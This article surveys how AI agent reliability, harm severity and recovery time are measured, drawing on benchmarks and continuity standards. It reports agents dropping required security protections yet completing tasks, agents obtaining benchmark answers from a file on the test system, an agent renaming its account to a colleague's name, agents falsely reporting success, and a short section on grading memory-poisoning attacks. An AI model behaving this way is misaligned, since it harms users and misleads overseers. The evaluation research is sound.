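An agent that falls from 80% to 72% accuracy scores 0.9, and so does one that falls from 20% to 18%. The injected faults were errors in tool calls, authentication and the services behind the tools, each with a probability of 20%. An agent can respond to a visible error by retrying or using another tool. The score doesn't show how long that takes or whether the agent does any damage in the meantime. It also gives little information about silent faults such as the false exchange rate.

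### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models in the preprint and 15 in the final version. The 15 models were released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks were 165 from GAIA, a test of general assistants that browse the web and work with files, and the airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

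The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Excluding the faulty tasks improved the safety scores of almost all agents. A mistake in a benchmark can therefore make an agent look more harmful than it is.

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, but agents that could solve a task still often failed it on another attempt. The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds.

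Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* now has results for the 15 models in the final paper, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The most reliable agent scores 0.87 for reliability and 74.6% for accuracy, while the most accurate agent scores 0.85 and 80.0%. At the bottom, an agent with 16.7% accuracy still scores 0.69 for reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

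The tracker also lists corrections. An error in the original formula for outcome consistency gave a task a score of zero unless all five runs had the same result. The new formula is $(2p - 1)^2$, where $p$ is the success rate, so an agent that succeeds four times out of five gets 0.36 for that task. The researchers also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file on the test system or from public copies online, and they blocked access to both. The general trend remained after these changes.

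Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability probably comes from how the overall reliability score is calculated. It averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and every agent on the tracker already scores between 0.84 and 0.99 for robustness, so a third of the score has little room to rise. Eight of the 15 agents have a perfect score for fault robustness, including the one with 16.7% accuracy. A 10-point rise in accuracy and a 0.1 rise in reliability are different quantities, so comparing the slopes of the two trends doesn't prove much by itself. The evidence on consistency is stronger, because agents have plenty of room to improve there and have improved little.

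Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measure because a capable agent is certain to be reliable only if its accuracy is perfect. Two agents with 80% accuracy can behave very differently. If an agent always fails the same 20% of tasks, its operator can send those tasks to a person, but the operator can't plan for an agent that fails a different 20% each time.

### Why an average hides severity

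Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent scores 0.85 on each of the other three dimensions and commits a high-severity violation in one of every 50 tasks, with no other violations. Its safety score is 0.98, so including safety in the average would raise its overall score from 0.85 to 0.88 despite those violations. They therefore treat safety as a separate, hard constraint, which any fall in the safety metrics violates.

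But the safety score is also an average, so it can hide the same thing. The problem is easier to see in dollars. Each of the three agents below has failed 100 times, with almost the same average loss.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | 99 of $1, one of $10,000 | 100 of $101 | 90 of $1, ten of $1,001 |
| Average loss | $100.99 | $101 | $101 |
| Worst loss | $10,000 | $101 | $1,001 |
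| Share of losses above $500 | 1% | 0% | 10% |

A large company that can absorb any of these losses may be right to decide by the average, since the total cost is the same. A small business that a $10,000 loss would bankrupt should avoid agent A. If every loss above $500 requires a report to a regulator, agent C is the worst choice. The average doesn't show the worst loss or the share above a limit, and neither of these measures can replace the other.

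The Princeton weights would make agent A look better than agent B. If a $1 loss counts as low severity, $101 as medium and $10,000 as high, agent A's average weight is 0.26 and agent B's is 0.5. Their harm scores are then 0.74 and 0.5, where higher is better. This happens because the largest loss is 10,000 times the smallest, while the highest weight is only four times the lowest.

Violations look more severe on the tracker than in the paper. Rabanser and colleagues describe harm scores as generally high and most violations as low to moderate in severity. On the tracker, ten of the 15 agents have a harm score of 0.50 or less, so their violating tasks have an average weight of at least 0.5, the weight for medium severity. Most violations could still be minor, but only if a substantial share of the rest are severe. The paper's chart of τ-bench violations by grade is more informative here than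 any single score.

Worst-case measures also have a weakness, because they depend on how many runs the evaluator does. An agent that attempts 26 tasks five times each has 130 runs. If it causes a disaster once in every 1,000 runs on average, and the runs are independent, there is an 88% chance that the test won't include one. The worst observed loss would then come from an ordinary failure. An evaluator who reports that loss should also report the number of runs. Even 130 runs without a disaster can't rule out a disaster rate of 1 or 2%.

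### Grading attacks by their consequences

Researchers usually report only how often attacks succeed, but two proposals from 2026 score how severe they are. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, grades an attack by the most serious action it gets the agent to take. On such a scale, getting the agent to read a private file and getting it to send the file to a stranger can receive different grades, even if a benchmark counts both as successes.

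In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) objects that defenders can't work out what to fix from a severity grade. When an attack fails, the model may have recognised it and refused, or the software around the model may have blocked the action. Han's method separates these cases, but he regards it as complementary to severity grading.

Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, measure the damage instead of the action. Before the test, they set a list of checks for each task, with each check scored from 0 to 1. They then run the agent twice from the same starting point, once with a normal entry in its memory and once with an altered one. The attack's severity is the average increase in operational loss, which they calculate from the checks. If the checks count equally, and the agent passes nine of ten in the normal run and six of ten in the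 altered one, the loss rises by 0.3.

Like REPA's paired runs, this method separates the effect of the attack from the agent's ordinary mistakes, but the result depends on the list of checks. If "the right person was paid" and "the confirmation email was sent" count equally, a misdirected payment lowers the score no more than a missing email. A grade based on the kind of action ignores the amount involved, so a $5 transfer and a $50,000 transfer get the same grade.

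### Who sets the weights

Researchers chose the weights in all of these scores, and reasonable choices can reverse a ranking. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) also uses three grades, but weights them 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Suppose two agents each complete 100 tasks. The first has two high-severity violations, and the second has seven low-severity violations in separate tasks. The second agent's weighted total is higher with these weights (7/3 against 2), but would be lower if a low-severity violation counted for a quarter as much as a high-severity one (7/4 against 2).

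| | Princeton weights | Weights of Dimino and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Two high-severity violations | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Seven low-severity violations | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 | 7 × 1/3 ≈ 2.33 |

The first agent is more harmful under the Princeton weights but less harmful under the other set. Neither paper derives its weights from recorded losses.

Dimino and colleagues designed their score for harmful answers, not for actions. It reduces the penalty for a harmful answer if the judges find a legal or ethical disclaimer in it. That discount would be hard to justify for an agent with access to money, because a warning might discourage someone from following bad advice but doesn't make a wrong payment smaller.

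A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research papers, strongly recommends the Princeton preprint but criticises its equal weighting. The reviewer points out that breaking a rule in financial services costs far more than an unpredictable computing bill, while the reverse may be true for a research assistant. The reviewer asks for a guide to setting the weights based on whether an action can be reversed, whether a person checks it and how much is at stake. The reviewer also warns that nobody has established how reliably the model judge grades harm, and that related metrics may count the same property twice.

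The tracker gives some support to the last concern. The six agents with more than 65% accuracy all score at least 0.79 on predictability, and the other nine score 0.74 or less. A higher reliability score may therefore partly reflect higher accuracy, even though Rabanser and colleagues meant to measure the two separately.

In the final version, Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics and weights is subjective and that the model judge may be unreliable. They plan to develop safety metrics that people have checked or that need no judge. They say users can change the weights or leave out metrics to suit their application. That is reasonable for a hospital or bank that knows its risks, but two organisations could then publish different scores for the same agent. If evaluators also published the number of violations at each grade and a description of each severe one, readers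 could apply their own weights.

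## Tests of whether agents undo damage, and how fast

A severity grade describes a failure at one moment. If an agent pays a hotel bill twice, the mistake gets the same grade whether the agent gets the second payment back ten minutes later or nobody ever corrects it. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to keep watching after the fault and record what the agent changed in the outside world. Several tests from 2026 count how often agents recover, but few measure how long recovery takes.

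### Paired runs and a ledger of effects

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies one kind of fault, the lost acknowledgment. For example, an agent asks a payment service to renew a subscription. The service charges the customer, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent sees only an error. Trying again could charge the customer twice, but if the request had never gone through, giving up would let the subscription lapse.

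Each test pairs a normal run with one in which the researchers inject a single fault, using the same task, model and random seed for both. A ledger between the agent and its tools records every call, including its target, whether it had an external effect, whether the agent received a confirmation, and the time. A program then checks the ledger and the final state. The faulted run counts as a recovery only if it reaches the goal with no required effect missing or duplicated. The agent can take any route to the goal, so the score can count recoveries that exact matching would miss.

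Suppose an evaluator runs 100 pairs. The agent succeeds in 80 of them without the fault and in 50 with it, and 48 of those 50 are among the 80. Then

$$\text{overall recovery} = \frac{50}{100} = 0.50, \qquad \text{recovery among competent runs} = \frac{48}{80} = 0.60.$$

The other two successes came in pairs where the agent failed without the fault, through ordinary variation between runs.

The second measure separates the ability to recover from the ability to do the task at all. Another agent might succeed in 50 of 100 pairs without the fault, and in 45 of those 50 with it. Its overall recovery is only 0.45 because it often fails even without the fault, but it copes well with faults, and its recovery among competent runs is 0.90. The second measure can also make an agent that manages only the easy tasks look better than it is, so readers need both.

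The duplicate rate is the share of all faulted runs in which the agent made the same outside change more than once. Each such run counts once, regardless of how many duplicates it contains or how large they are.

### How often the agents recovered

The main study used 12 workflows, such as a wire transfer, a database migration and an urgent page to an engineer. Sah and colleagues ran them with two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, producing 2,880 pairs. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of the normal runs. With the fault, they succeeded in 39.0% of all pairs and 46.7% of the competent pairs.

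The researchers also compared ways of recovering. The simplest was to retry a failed call up to three times. Another added an idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request and ignore it. They later ran the same tests on two commercial models.

| Models | Success without the fault | Recovery among competent runs: plain retry | With keys | Runs with duplicates, plain retry |
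|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Llama models | 83.5% | 42.8% | 53.5% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.7% | 21.1% | 33.3% | 65.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.7% | 21.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

A third method, which kept a local journal of the agent's calls, did only slightly better than plain retrying. The journal recorded the requests the agent had sent, but not whether the server had acted on them.

The commercial models recovered half as often as the much smaller Llama models in these tests, but the data are too limited to establish a real difference. The 95% interval for the recovery rate runs from 2.7% to 43.9% for Gemini and from 0% to 50% for GLM. Sah and colleagues ran each workflow 20 times per configuration, which makes the result for each workflow precise, but they tested only 12 workflows, which is few to generalise from. For the same reason, the 10.7-point gain from keys on the Llama models could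 be due to chance.

The results for individual workflows are more informative than the averages. With plain retrying, the Llama models recovered in 0% of competent runs on five workflows, 100% on three, and somewhere in between on three more. They never completed the twelfth, even without a fault. In the five workflows with no recoveries, the service carried out every repeated request, so retrying always caused a duplicate. In the three with full recovery, something in the service made repetition harmless. For example, the version-control system Git rejects a second release tag with the same name.

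The rate therefore depends heavily on which services the researchers picked. They confirmed this by making all 12 services recognise repeated requests. Recovery among competent runs of the same commercial models rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, with no duplicates in 960 pairs. Of the 21 competent pairs that still failed, 17 broke down before the agent had called any tool.

A company can't apply a recovery rate from a benchmark like this to its own agent, because its payment provider may handle repeated requests differently. The company would have to run the paired test on its own tools. The experiment also suggests that changing the tools can be more effective than choosing a better model.

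### The moment of the fault

On four workflows, Sah and colleagues also compared the effects of a fault before the outside change began, partway through it and after it was complete. This comparison used only the commercial models and included a method that checks whether the first request went through before retrying.

| Recovery among competent runs | Fault before the change | Partway through | After the change |
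|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Retry with keys | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check, then retry | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

Retrying is safe before the change because there is nothing to duplicate. A migration interrupted partway may have created only some of its tables, and repeating the call doesn't fix that. All the recoveries in the middle column came from one cloud workflow, where the agent could see that the new service was already running and only had to redirect traffic to it. On the Git workflow, a leftover lock file blocked every attempt, because the agent could see the damage but had no permitted way to repair it.

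A single recovery rate therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports when the fault occurred. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point, citing earlier fault-injection work in which measuring recovery directly reversed published comparisons and the effect of a fault varied from one failure to the next.

Checking first scored even higher in another set of runs with the lost acknowledgment, with 100% recovery on all 11 workflows that the agents could do. But on seven of those, the agent had no way to check, so it didn't retry. This counted as recovery because the first request had gone through. If the request had never arrived, not retrying would have left the work undone.

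Despite the benchmark's name, none of these methods reversed a completed action, such as by refunding a duplicate charge. Sah and colleagues left out methods that do so because the agents had no reverse operations available. The rates measure how often an agent avoided making things worse. The formula for duplicates also has no term for a later refund, so an agent that charged twice and then returned the money would still count as having caused a duplicate.

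### Tasks completed without their protection

An agent can also reach the right final state, with no duplicates, after dropping a safeguard on the way. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *The Detour Is the Danger*. In an experiment with seven models and 756 runs, 50 runs lost a required security protection after a fault, and 39 of those (78%) still completed the task. In another with four models and 1,296 runs, 314 runs lost a protection and 284 of those (90%) completed the task. A test that checked only for task completion would count the completed runs as successful recoveries.

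In the first experiment, 84 of the 251 runs without an injected fault (33%) also lacked a required protection at some point. Ma and colleagues therefore separately counted losses of protection that followed a fault. Otherwise, a model that ignored safeguards from the start would appear to recover badly from a fault that had made no difference.

A further experiment tested a gate that blocks any action without its required protection, both alone and combined with guidance on permitted ways to finish the task. Agents without a defence lost protection in 97 runs, and those behind the gate never did. A working gate should achieve this, so the number of tasks the agents could still complete when a fault occurred is more informative.

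GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly weak model, completed 9 of 35 runs with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance. The gain was 30.6 percentage points in a matched comparison, but the interval reaches zero, so it could be due to chance. The evidence is firmer for DeepSeek Flash, which completed 28 of 36 runs with blocking alone and 35 of 35 with guidance. Its matched gain was 22.2 points, with an interval of 8.3 to 36.1. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed almost every run with blocking alone, so guidance could add little.

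Given these results, evaluators should count completed runs separately from runs completed with every protection in place. Without a defence, Qwen Plus completed 30 of 36 tasks after a fault, a recovery rate of 83%, but it completed only 7 (19%) with every protection in place.

### Few tests report time

Ma and colleagues report no recovery times. In Sah and colleagues' tests, faulted runs lasted 3.8 seconds on average and normal runs 2.9 seconds. The difference isn't a recovery time, because the faulted runs include some that recovered and some that charged someone twice and stopped. The ledger has a timestamp for every call, so Sah and colleagues could probably calculate recovery times without new experiments.

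Sigdel and Baral (2026) list time to recovery among the measures in *ToolMisuseBench* but don't report results for it. They tested three rule-based agents on 1,000 tasks with faults such as timeouts and changed tool interfaces. Adding a rule that repairs malformed calls raised the recovery rate from 0 to 0.25, but task success stayed at 0.25. On tasks with timeouts, the agent without the rule succeeded about half the time but scored zero for recovery. Sigdel and Baral give no formula for recovery, so it is unclear what counted as recovery for the agent with the rule but not for the one without it.

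Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, propose a measure called expected recovery regret (ERR). It compares an agent's recovery method with the best possible one:

$$\text{ERR} = \text{expected loss of this method} - \text{expected loss of the best method}.$$

A step adds 1 to the loss if it ends with an unresolved tool failure, plus up to 0.5 for the amount of text the model processed. Each step has 10% less weight than the one before it. In the eight-call expense example, the payment in the last call would have less than half the weight of reading the receipt in the first. The loss also doesn't include elapsed time, so waiting an hour for a service to come back adds no more to it than waiting a second.

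Nobody knows the best possible method, so Vuddanti and Chittiprolu measure regret against the best one they tested. That method should then have a regret of zero, but the lowest value in their main results is 1.87. Either they calculated the results with a different definition from the one they published, or they compared against a method they don't list. Until they clear this up, it is hard to assess their main claim that a simple formula based on success and cost predicts regret to within 5%.

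*EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "recovery" to mean that an agent looks up a fact its tools left out, such as a payment limit, before deciding whether to act. This is a way to prevent damage rather than repair it, so it has no repair time.

When researchers report recovery times, they are often short. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* gives 1 to 2.5 seconds per tool failure for agents that ask the model what to do next. But when several tools failed in combinations the designers had not foreseen, some systems skipped steps without warning and never recovered. The paper calls the recovery time in those cases "effectively infinite". An average recovery time has to leave these cases out, which makes the system look fast.

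### Ten runs with a 30-minute limit

Suppose an evaluator injects a fault into ten runs and watches each for 30 minutes. Five recover, after 1, 2, 2, 4 and 7 minutes, and the other five are still broken at the limit. The mean of the recovered runs is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 7}{5} = 3.2 \text{ minutes}.$$

If the evaluator counts each unrecovered run as 30 minutes, the mean is

$$\frac{16 + 5 \times 30}{10} = 16.6 \text{ minutes}.$$

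The mean of 3.2 minutes covers only the runs that recovered, so it can rise when the agent improves. If an improved agent also repairs a sixth run after 25 minutes, the mean for recovered runs rises from 3.2 to 6.8 minutes. The mean that counts unrecovered runs at the time limit falls from 16.6 to 16.1 minutes, as it should when an agent improves.

But the true mean recovery time is higher than 16.6 minutes, because the five runs still broken at 30 minutes would have taken longer than that to recover, if they recovered at all. If the evaluator had watched for an hour and seen no further recoveries, the figure would have been 31.6 minutes. The 16.6-minute figure is best described as the average time spent broken during the first 30 minutes.

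Statisticians call the five unfinished times censored. The evaluator doesn't know how long recovery would take, only that it would take more than 30 minutes. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they use a survival curve to deal with it. For recovery, the curve $S(t)$ shows the share of runs still broken at time $t$:

| Minutes since the fault | Runs recovered so far | Share still broken, $S(t)$ |
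|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.5 |

The curve shows that this agent either recovers within seven minutes or has still not recovered after half an hour, a pattern that can't be seen from either mean. A reader can also use the curve to find the share of runs that miss any deadline up to 30 minutes, such as one set by the task's continuity rules. The area under the curve up to the limit is 16.6 minutes, the same as the second mean.

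With only ten runs, the curve is uncertain. If five recover, the true recovery rate could plausibly be between about 24% and 76%.

Sometimes the evaluator loses sight of a run before the limit, for example because the test server crashes. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, then uses each run for as long as it was under observation:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

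where $d_i$ is the number of runs that recover at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ is the number still broken and under observation just before then. Suppose one of the five unrecovered runs drops out at minute 3 because of a crash. Six runs are left when the next one recovers at minute 4, and five when another recovers at minute 7, so

$$S(7) = 0.7 \times \frac{5}{6} \times \frac{4}{5} \approx 0.47.$$

Treating the crashed run as a failure would give 0.50, and deleting it would give 0.44.

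This method assumes that the runs that drop out had the same prospects as those that continue. It gives badly wrong results when an agent wrongly reports success and ends the run. Suppose all five unrecovered runs end this way at minute 3. If the evaluator treats them as censored, only two runs remain. One recovers at minute 4 and the other at minute 7, so the curve falls to zero, as if every fault were repaired within seven minutes. A run that ends with the damage in place should count as broken up to the limit.

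*SatMend* (2026), a system that uses agents to repair software on satellites, gives a real example of such a curve, which rises because it counts repairs. After 90 seconds, the system had restored 173 faulty applications, compared with 72 for a competing system. By the 600-second limit, it had restored 192. The first 90 seconds matter because the first period of contact with the ground ends then.

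### Time to detect, stop and restore

A total recovery time doesn't show which part of the response was slow. In the expense example, a better alarm could have shortened the 40 minutes before detection, while faster repair would have shortened only the 75 minutes after the agent stopped.

*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) shows why it matters to measure each part of recovery time separately. It compares an agent that repairs failed online services with Kubernetes, standard software that restarts them automatically. For services that receive requests from outside, the agent took 73.4 seconds and Kubernetes took 75.1. The agent spent about 13 seconds on the model's reasoning and about 60 on restarting the service. For services that restart quickly, those 13 seconds made the agent 2.3 times slower than Kubernetes. A faster model would therefore help more with these services than with the ones that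 receive outside requests, where restarting takes most of the time.

The starting point for measuring recovery time also needs to be clear. *From Detection to Action* (2026), which tests agents that control industrial processes, separates the time for each decision from the total time until the process is stable again. However, it starts the total at "fault onset (or detection)", and in the expense example those two points are 40 minutes apart.

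An average detection time leaves out faults that nobody detected. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a language model annotated 95 failed runs by teams of agents. An agent or tool had flagged a problem in 29 of them, so an average detection time would leave out the other 66. An evaluator can avoid this by plotting separate curves for detection, stopping and restoration, each starting at the fault and including every run.

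Wang and colleagues describe a run from an earlier benchmark that would stay at the top of all three curves. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for some information. Instead, it renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for 81 turns. The run ended after 22 minutes, with the mistake undetected and the account still under the wrong name.

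Detecting errors did little good in the study's 95 annotated runs. Agents responded in 34 of them, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the original error. Often the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it. These figures don't show how often agents recover in general, because the study included only failed runs. A model annotated the runs, and no person has checked a sample of its annotations.

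According to the same annotations, restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would probably have repeated the error.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Restoring an agent's memory does not undo its effects on other systems, and can add to them. If an agent makes a payment and someone then restores it to an earlier state, it may have no record of the payment and make it again. Wang and colleagues note that current frameworks for restoring agents allow this.

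Sah and colleagues sort their workflows by whether a further action can reverse the effect. One is reversible, nine can be compensated for and two are irreversible. Compensation can leave some harm in place. A refund returns the money from a duplicate charge, but the customer may already have missed a rent payment because of it. The two irreversible cases are an urgent page to an engineer and a notification to several outside systems. Ma and colleagues name more serious ones, disclosing private records and uploading sensitive files. Deleting an uploaded file doesn't remove copies that someone has already made.

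Such harms have no restoration time, so the time to stop matters most. If an agent sends ten customer records a minute to a stranger, 40 records have gone when someone stops it after four minutes, and 450 after 45 minutes. An evaluator should report the number of records sent alongside the time to stop. On a restoration curve, the run should count as unrestored until the time limit, even if the service is working normally a minute after the agent is stopped.

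## Tolerable downtime in continuity and safety standards

A 20-minute outage hardly matters to someone searching for academic papers, but it could be dangerous on a hospital ward. Fang and colleagues suggested recovery in under a second for medical agents and in hours for academic tools, without explaining how they chose those limits. Business continuity planners, financial regulators and car engineers already have methods for setting such limits. They estimate how the harm from a failure grows over time, then work out how much time is available to deal with the failure.

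### Business continuity

ISO 22301 is the international standard for keeping an organisation running through a disruption. Its basic limit is the maximum tolerable period of disruption. This is the time it would take for the harm from not providing a service to become unacceptable, according to the definition quoted in Mid Sussex District Council's *Business Continuity Policy Appendix A*. Some organisations call this the maximum acceptable outage, and BSI (2024), the British standards body, treats the two terms as equivalent.

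An organisation sets its own limit on downtime, using a business impact analysis of how the harm grows during a disruption. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Business impact analysis* defines the analysis as having to justify the requirements as well as state them, so an organisation that sets a four-hour limit must explain what would go wrong in the fifth hour. ISO's *Security and resilience* (2021), a guide to these analyses, covers reviewing them periodically, for example every year or after a significant change. For an agent, a new model or tool would probably count as such a change.

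The US standards agency NIST has a contingency planning guide for federal computer systems, SP 800-34, which uses three quantities:

- **Maximum tolerable downtime** is the longest total interruption to a process that its owner will accept.
- **The recovery time objective** is the longest that one part of the system, such as a database, can stay unavailable before the effects on the rest become unacceptable.
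- **The recovery point objective** is the point before the disruption to which the organisation must be able to restore its data. If the objective is one hour, the organisation can lose up to an hour of recent data.

The recovery time objective is normally shorter than the tolerable downtime because staff need time to catch up after the system returns. If a process can stop for 12 hours and staff need three hours to re-enter lost data, the system has to be back within nine hours. BCMpedia's *Recovery Time Objective (RTO)* quotes a similar rule from the 2012 edition of ISO 22301.

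In NIST's invented example, an agency can go 72 hours without processing invoices but only 36 without answering inquiries, a disruption that would bring more than 500 complaints. The owner can't always choose the limit freely, because a federal directive limits the downtime of essential government functions to 12 hours.

NIST also recommends balancing the cost of downtime against the cost of recovering quickly. It draws one curve for each and treats the point where they cross as the best compromise, but that point isn't always the cheapest. Suppose downtime costs $100 an hour, and an organisation can choose between three recovery methods:

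| Recovery time | Cost of downtime | Cost of recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100 | $900 | $1,000 |
| 4 hours | $400 | $400 | $800 |
| 6 hours | $600 | $100 | $700 |

The two costs are equal at four hours, but their total is lower at six. The calculation also leaves out any harm to outsiders that the organisation doesn't pay for, so it is a poor way to set a safety limit.

NIST recommends different tests depending on how much harm an outage would do. For a low-impact system, the people responsible talk through a simulated disruption. For a moderate-impact system, they run an exercise that includes restoring data from a backup. For a high-impact system, they switch to another site and then fully restore the original system.

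### Financial regulation in the UK and the EU

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which regulates Britain's banks and insurers, explains its rules in *SS1/21 Operational resilience* (2021). It worked on the framework with the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and the three published their responses to consultation together in the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2021).

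Each firm has to identify its important business services and set an "impact tolerance", the maximum tolerable disruption, for each. The tolerance must include a length of time and can also include a number or value of transactions. The firm sets it at the point where further disruption would threaten the firm's own soundness, the protection of insurance customers or, for some firms, the UK's financial stability. To find that point, a firm can imagine the service being unavailable for a day, then for longer periods, until the consequences become unacceptable.

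The Prudential Regulation Authority tells firms to assume that a disruption will happen and to ignore its cause and probability when setting the tolerance. A firm therefore cannot justify a long outage by arguing that outages are unlikely. The tolerance also has to hold at peak times. The same service can have two tolerances, because the regulators protect different people. In the Authority's example, a disruption at a firm that holds securities for clients could harm consumers after six hours and threaten the firm after eight.

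The board must approve the tolerances and review them regularly. Firms test them against "severe but plausible" scenarios, using paper exercises, simulations or live systems. Since a transition period ended on 31 March 2025, firms have been expected to be able to stay within their tolerances in those scenarios. A firm remains responsible even if an outside supplier fails.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), usually called the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, covers banks, insurers, trading venues and many other financial firms. It has applied since 17 January 2025, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2022/2554* (2022). Firms must set recovery time and recovery point objectives for each function, considering whether the function is critical and how its failure could affect the market, according to the text in *Article 12 Digital Operational Resilience Act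 DORA Backup Policies and Procedures*. EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector* states that a firm's management body is responsible for its arrangements for technology risk.

A technical standard that the European Union adopted under DORA sets the limit directly for a few kinds of institution. Central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers and take on the risk that either defaults, must be able to restore critical functions within two hours. Securities depositories have the same limit for their critical or important functions, and trading venues must be able to resume trading "within or close to 2 hours". Many other firms depend on these institutions, so a long outage at one would cause harm far beyond it.

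The version of DORA published by the Council of the European Union requires all but the smallest firms to test the systems behind critical or important functions at least once a year. The technical standard requires test scenarios to cover outside technology suppliers where relevant, including a supplier's possible insolvency. EUR-Lex also describes simulated attacks at least every three years.

The standard also requires firms to log separately when an anomalous activity occurred and when they detected it. For the expense agent with the false exchange rate, the log would include both the time of the compromise (09:00) and the time of detection (09:40), so a regulator could calculate the recovery time from either.

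### Fault-tolerant time in cars

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, uses a different interval, the fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) quotes the standard's definition as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. *FTTI* (2024), an engineering blog post, adds that the definition assumes no safety mechanism has activated, and gives the example of unintended acceleration, with an interval of 500 milliseconds.

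Engineers derive the interval from the hazards that a fault could cause, using the shortest time across all of them. They set it for a whole vehicle function, such as acceleration, and then divide it between the parts of the response. In its safety manual, the chipmaker Texas Instruments describes how a safety mechanism first detects the fault, after which a reaction brings the system into a safe state. As the engineering blogger nvdungx explains, detection and reaction together have to take less time than the fault-tolerant interval:

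$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{react}} < t_{\text{fault-tolerant}}.$$

If the limit is 500 milliseconds, a car that takes 200 milliseconds to detect a fault and 250 to cut the power meets it. If detection takes 300, the total is 550, and the car may hit something before the power is cut. Engineers can test this by injecting a fault and timing how long the car takes to reach the safe state.

The car only has to stop being dangerous within 500 milliseconds, and the repair can wait for a garage. An agent needs a similar limit on how long a fault can go on before it may hurt someone, in addition to the limit that continuity rules set on how long a service is unavailable.

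The fault tolerant time interval is expressed in milliseconds, but it depends partly on judgement. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, engineers can record definitively when a fault occurs, but they currently use subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 requires engineers to identify and divide the interval but gives very little guidance on how to do so.

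### An impact analysis for three agents

Suppose a teaching hospital uses three agents. One advises nurses on medication doses, one pays suppliers' invoices, and one searches the literature for researchers. The figures below are illustrative, and a real hospital would have to get its own from the people who do the work.

The first step is to find out who depends on each agent and what happens as an outage continues.

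| Outage | Medication doses | Invoices | Literature search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Nurses ask the pharmacist | No effect | No effect |
| 1 hour | The pharmacist can't keep up and urgent doses are late | No effect | Researchers do other work |
| 1 day | Patients across the ward are at risk | Payments wait but are still on time | A review falls slightly behind |
| 1 week | Unacceptable long before this | Suppliers charge late fees and hold back deliveries | A research group may miss a deadline |

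From this, the hospital might set a tolerable downtime of 30 minutes for the medication agent, 72 hours for the invoice agent and seven days for the literature agent. It should check that these limits also hold at the worst time. If no pharmacist works at night, 30 minutes may be far too long, and the hospital would need a shorter limit or a pharmacist on call.

The second step is to list what each agent depends on. The medication agent needs the patient's weight, kidney function and current prescriptions, along with the hospital's dosing rules. The invoice agent needs the invoices, the suppliers' bank details, the ledger and a connection to the bank. The literature agent needs a search engine and its own notes. All three may depend on the same outside company for their language model. If so, an outage at that company would stop all three, and the hospital can't assume that staff from one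 department will be free to help another.

The third step is to subtract the time needed to catch up and decide how much data each agent can lose.

| Illustrative limit | Medication doses | Invoices | Literature search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable downtime | 30 minutes | 72 hours | 7 days |
| Time to catch up | 10 minutes to recheck recent advice | 12 hours to clear the backlog | 1 day to repeat searches |
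| Recovery time objective | 20 minutes | 60 hours | 6 days |
| Acceptable data loss | No record of a dose given | No record of a payment sent | 1 day of notes |

The invoice agent can be down for days, but it can't lose even a minute of payment records, because it might then pay the same invoices twice. A single label such as "critical" or "not critical" would hide the difference between these two limits.

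The final step is to set the order of recovery. If the shared model provider returns with limited capacity, the medication agent should get that capacity first. The hospital should restore and check the payment records before it lets the invoice agent make another payment.

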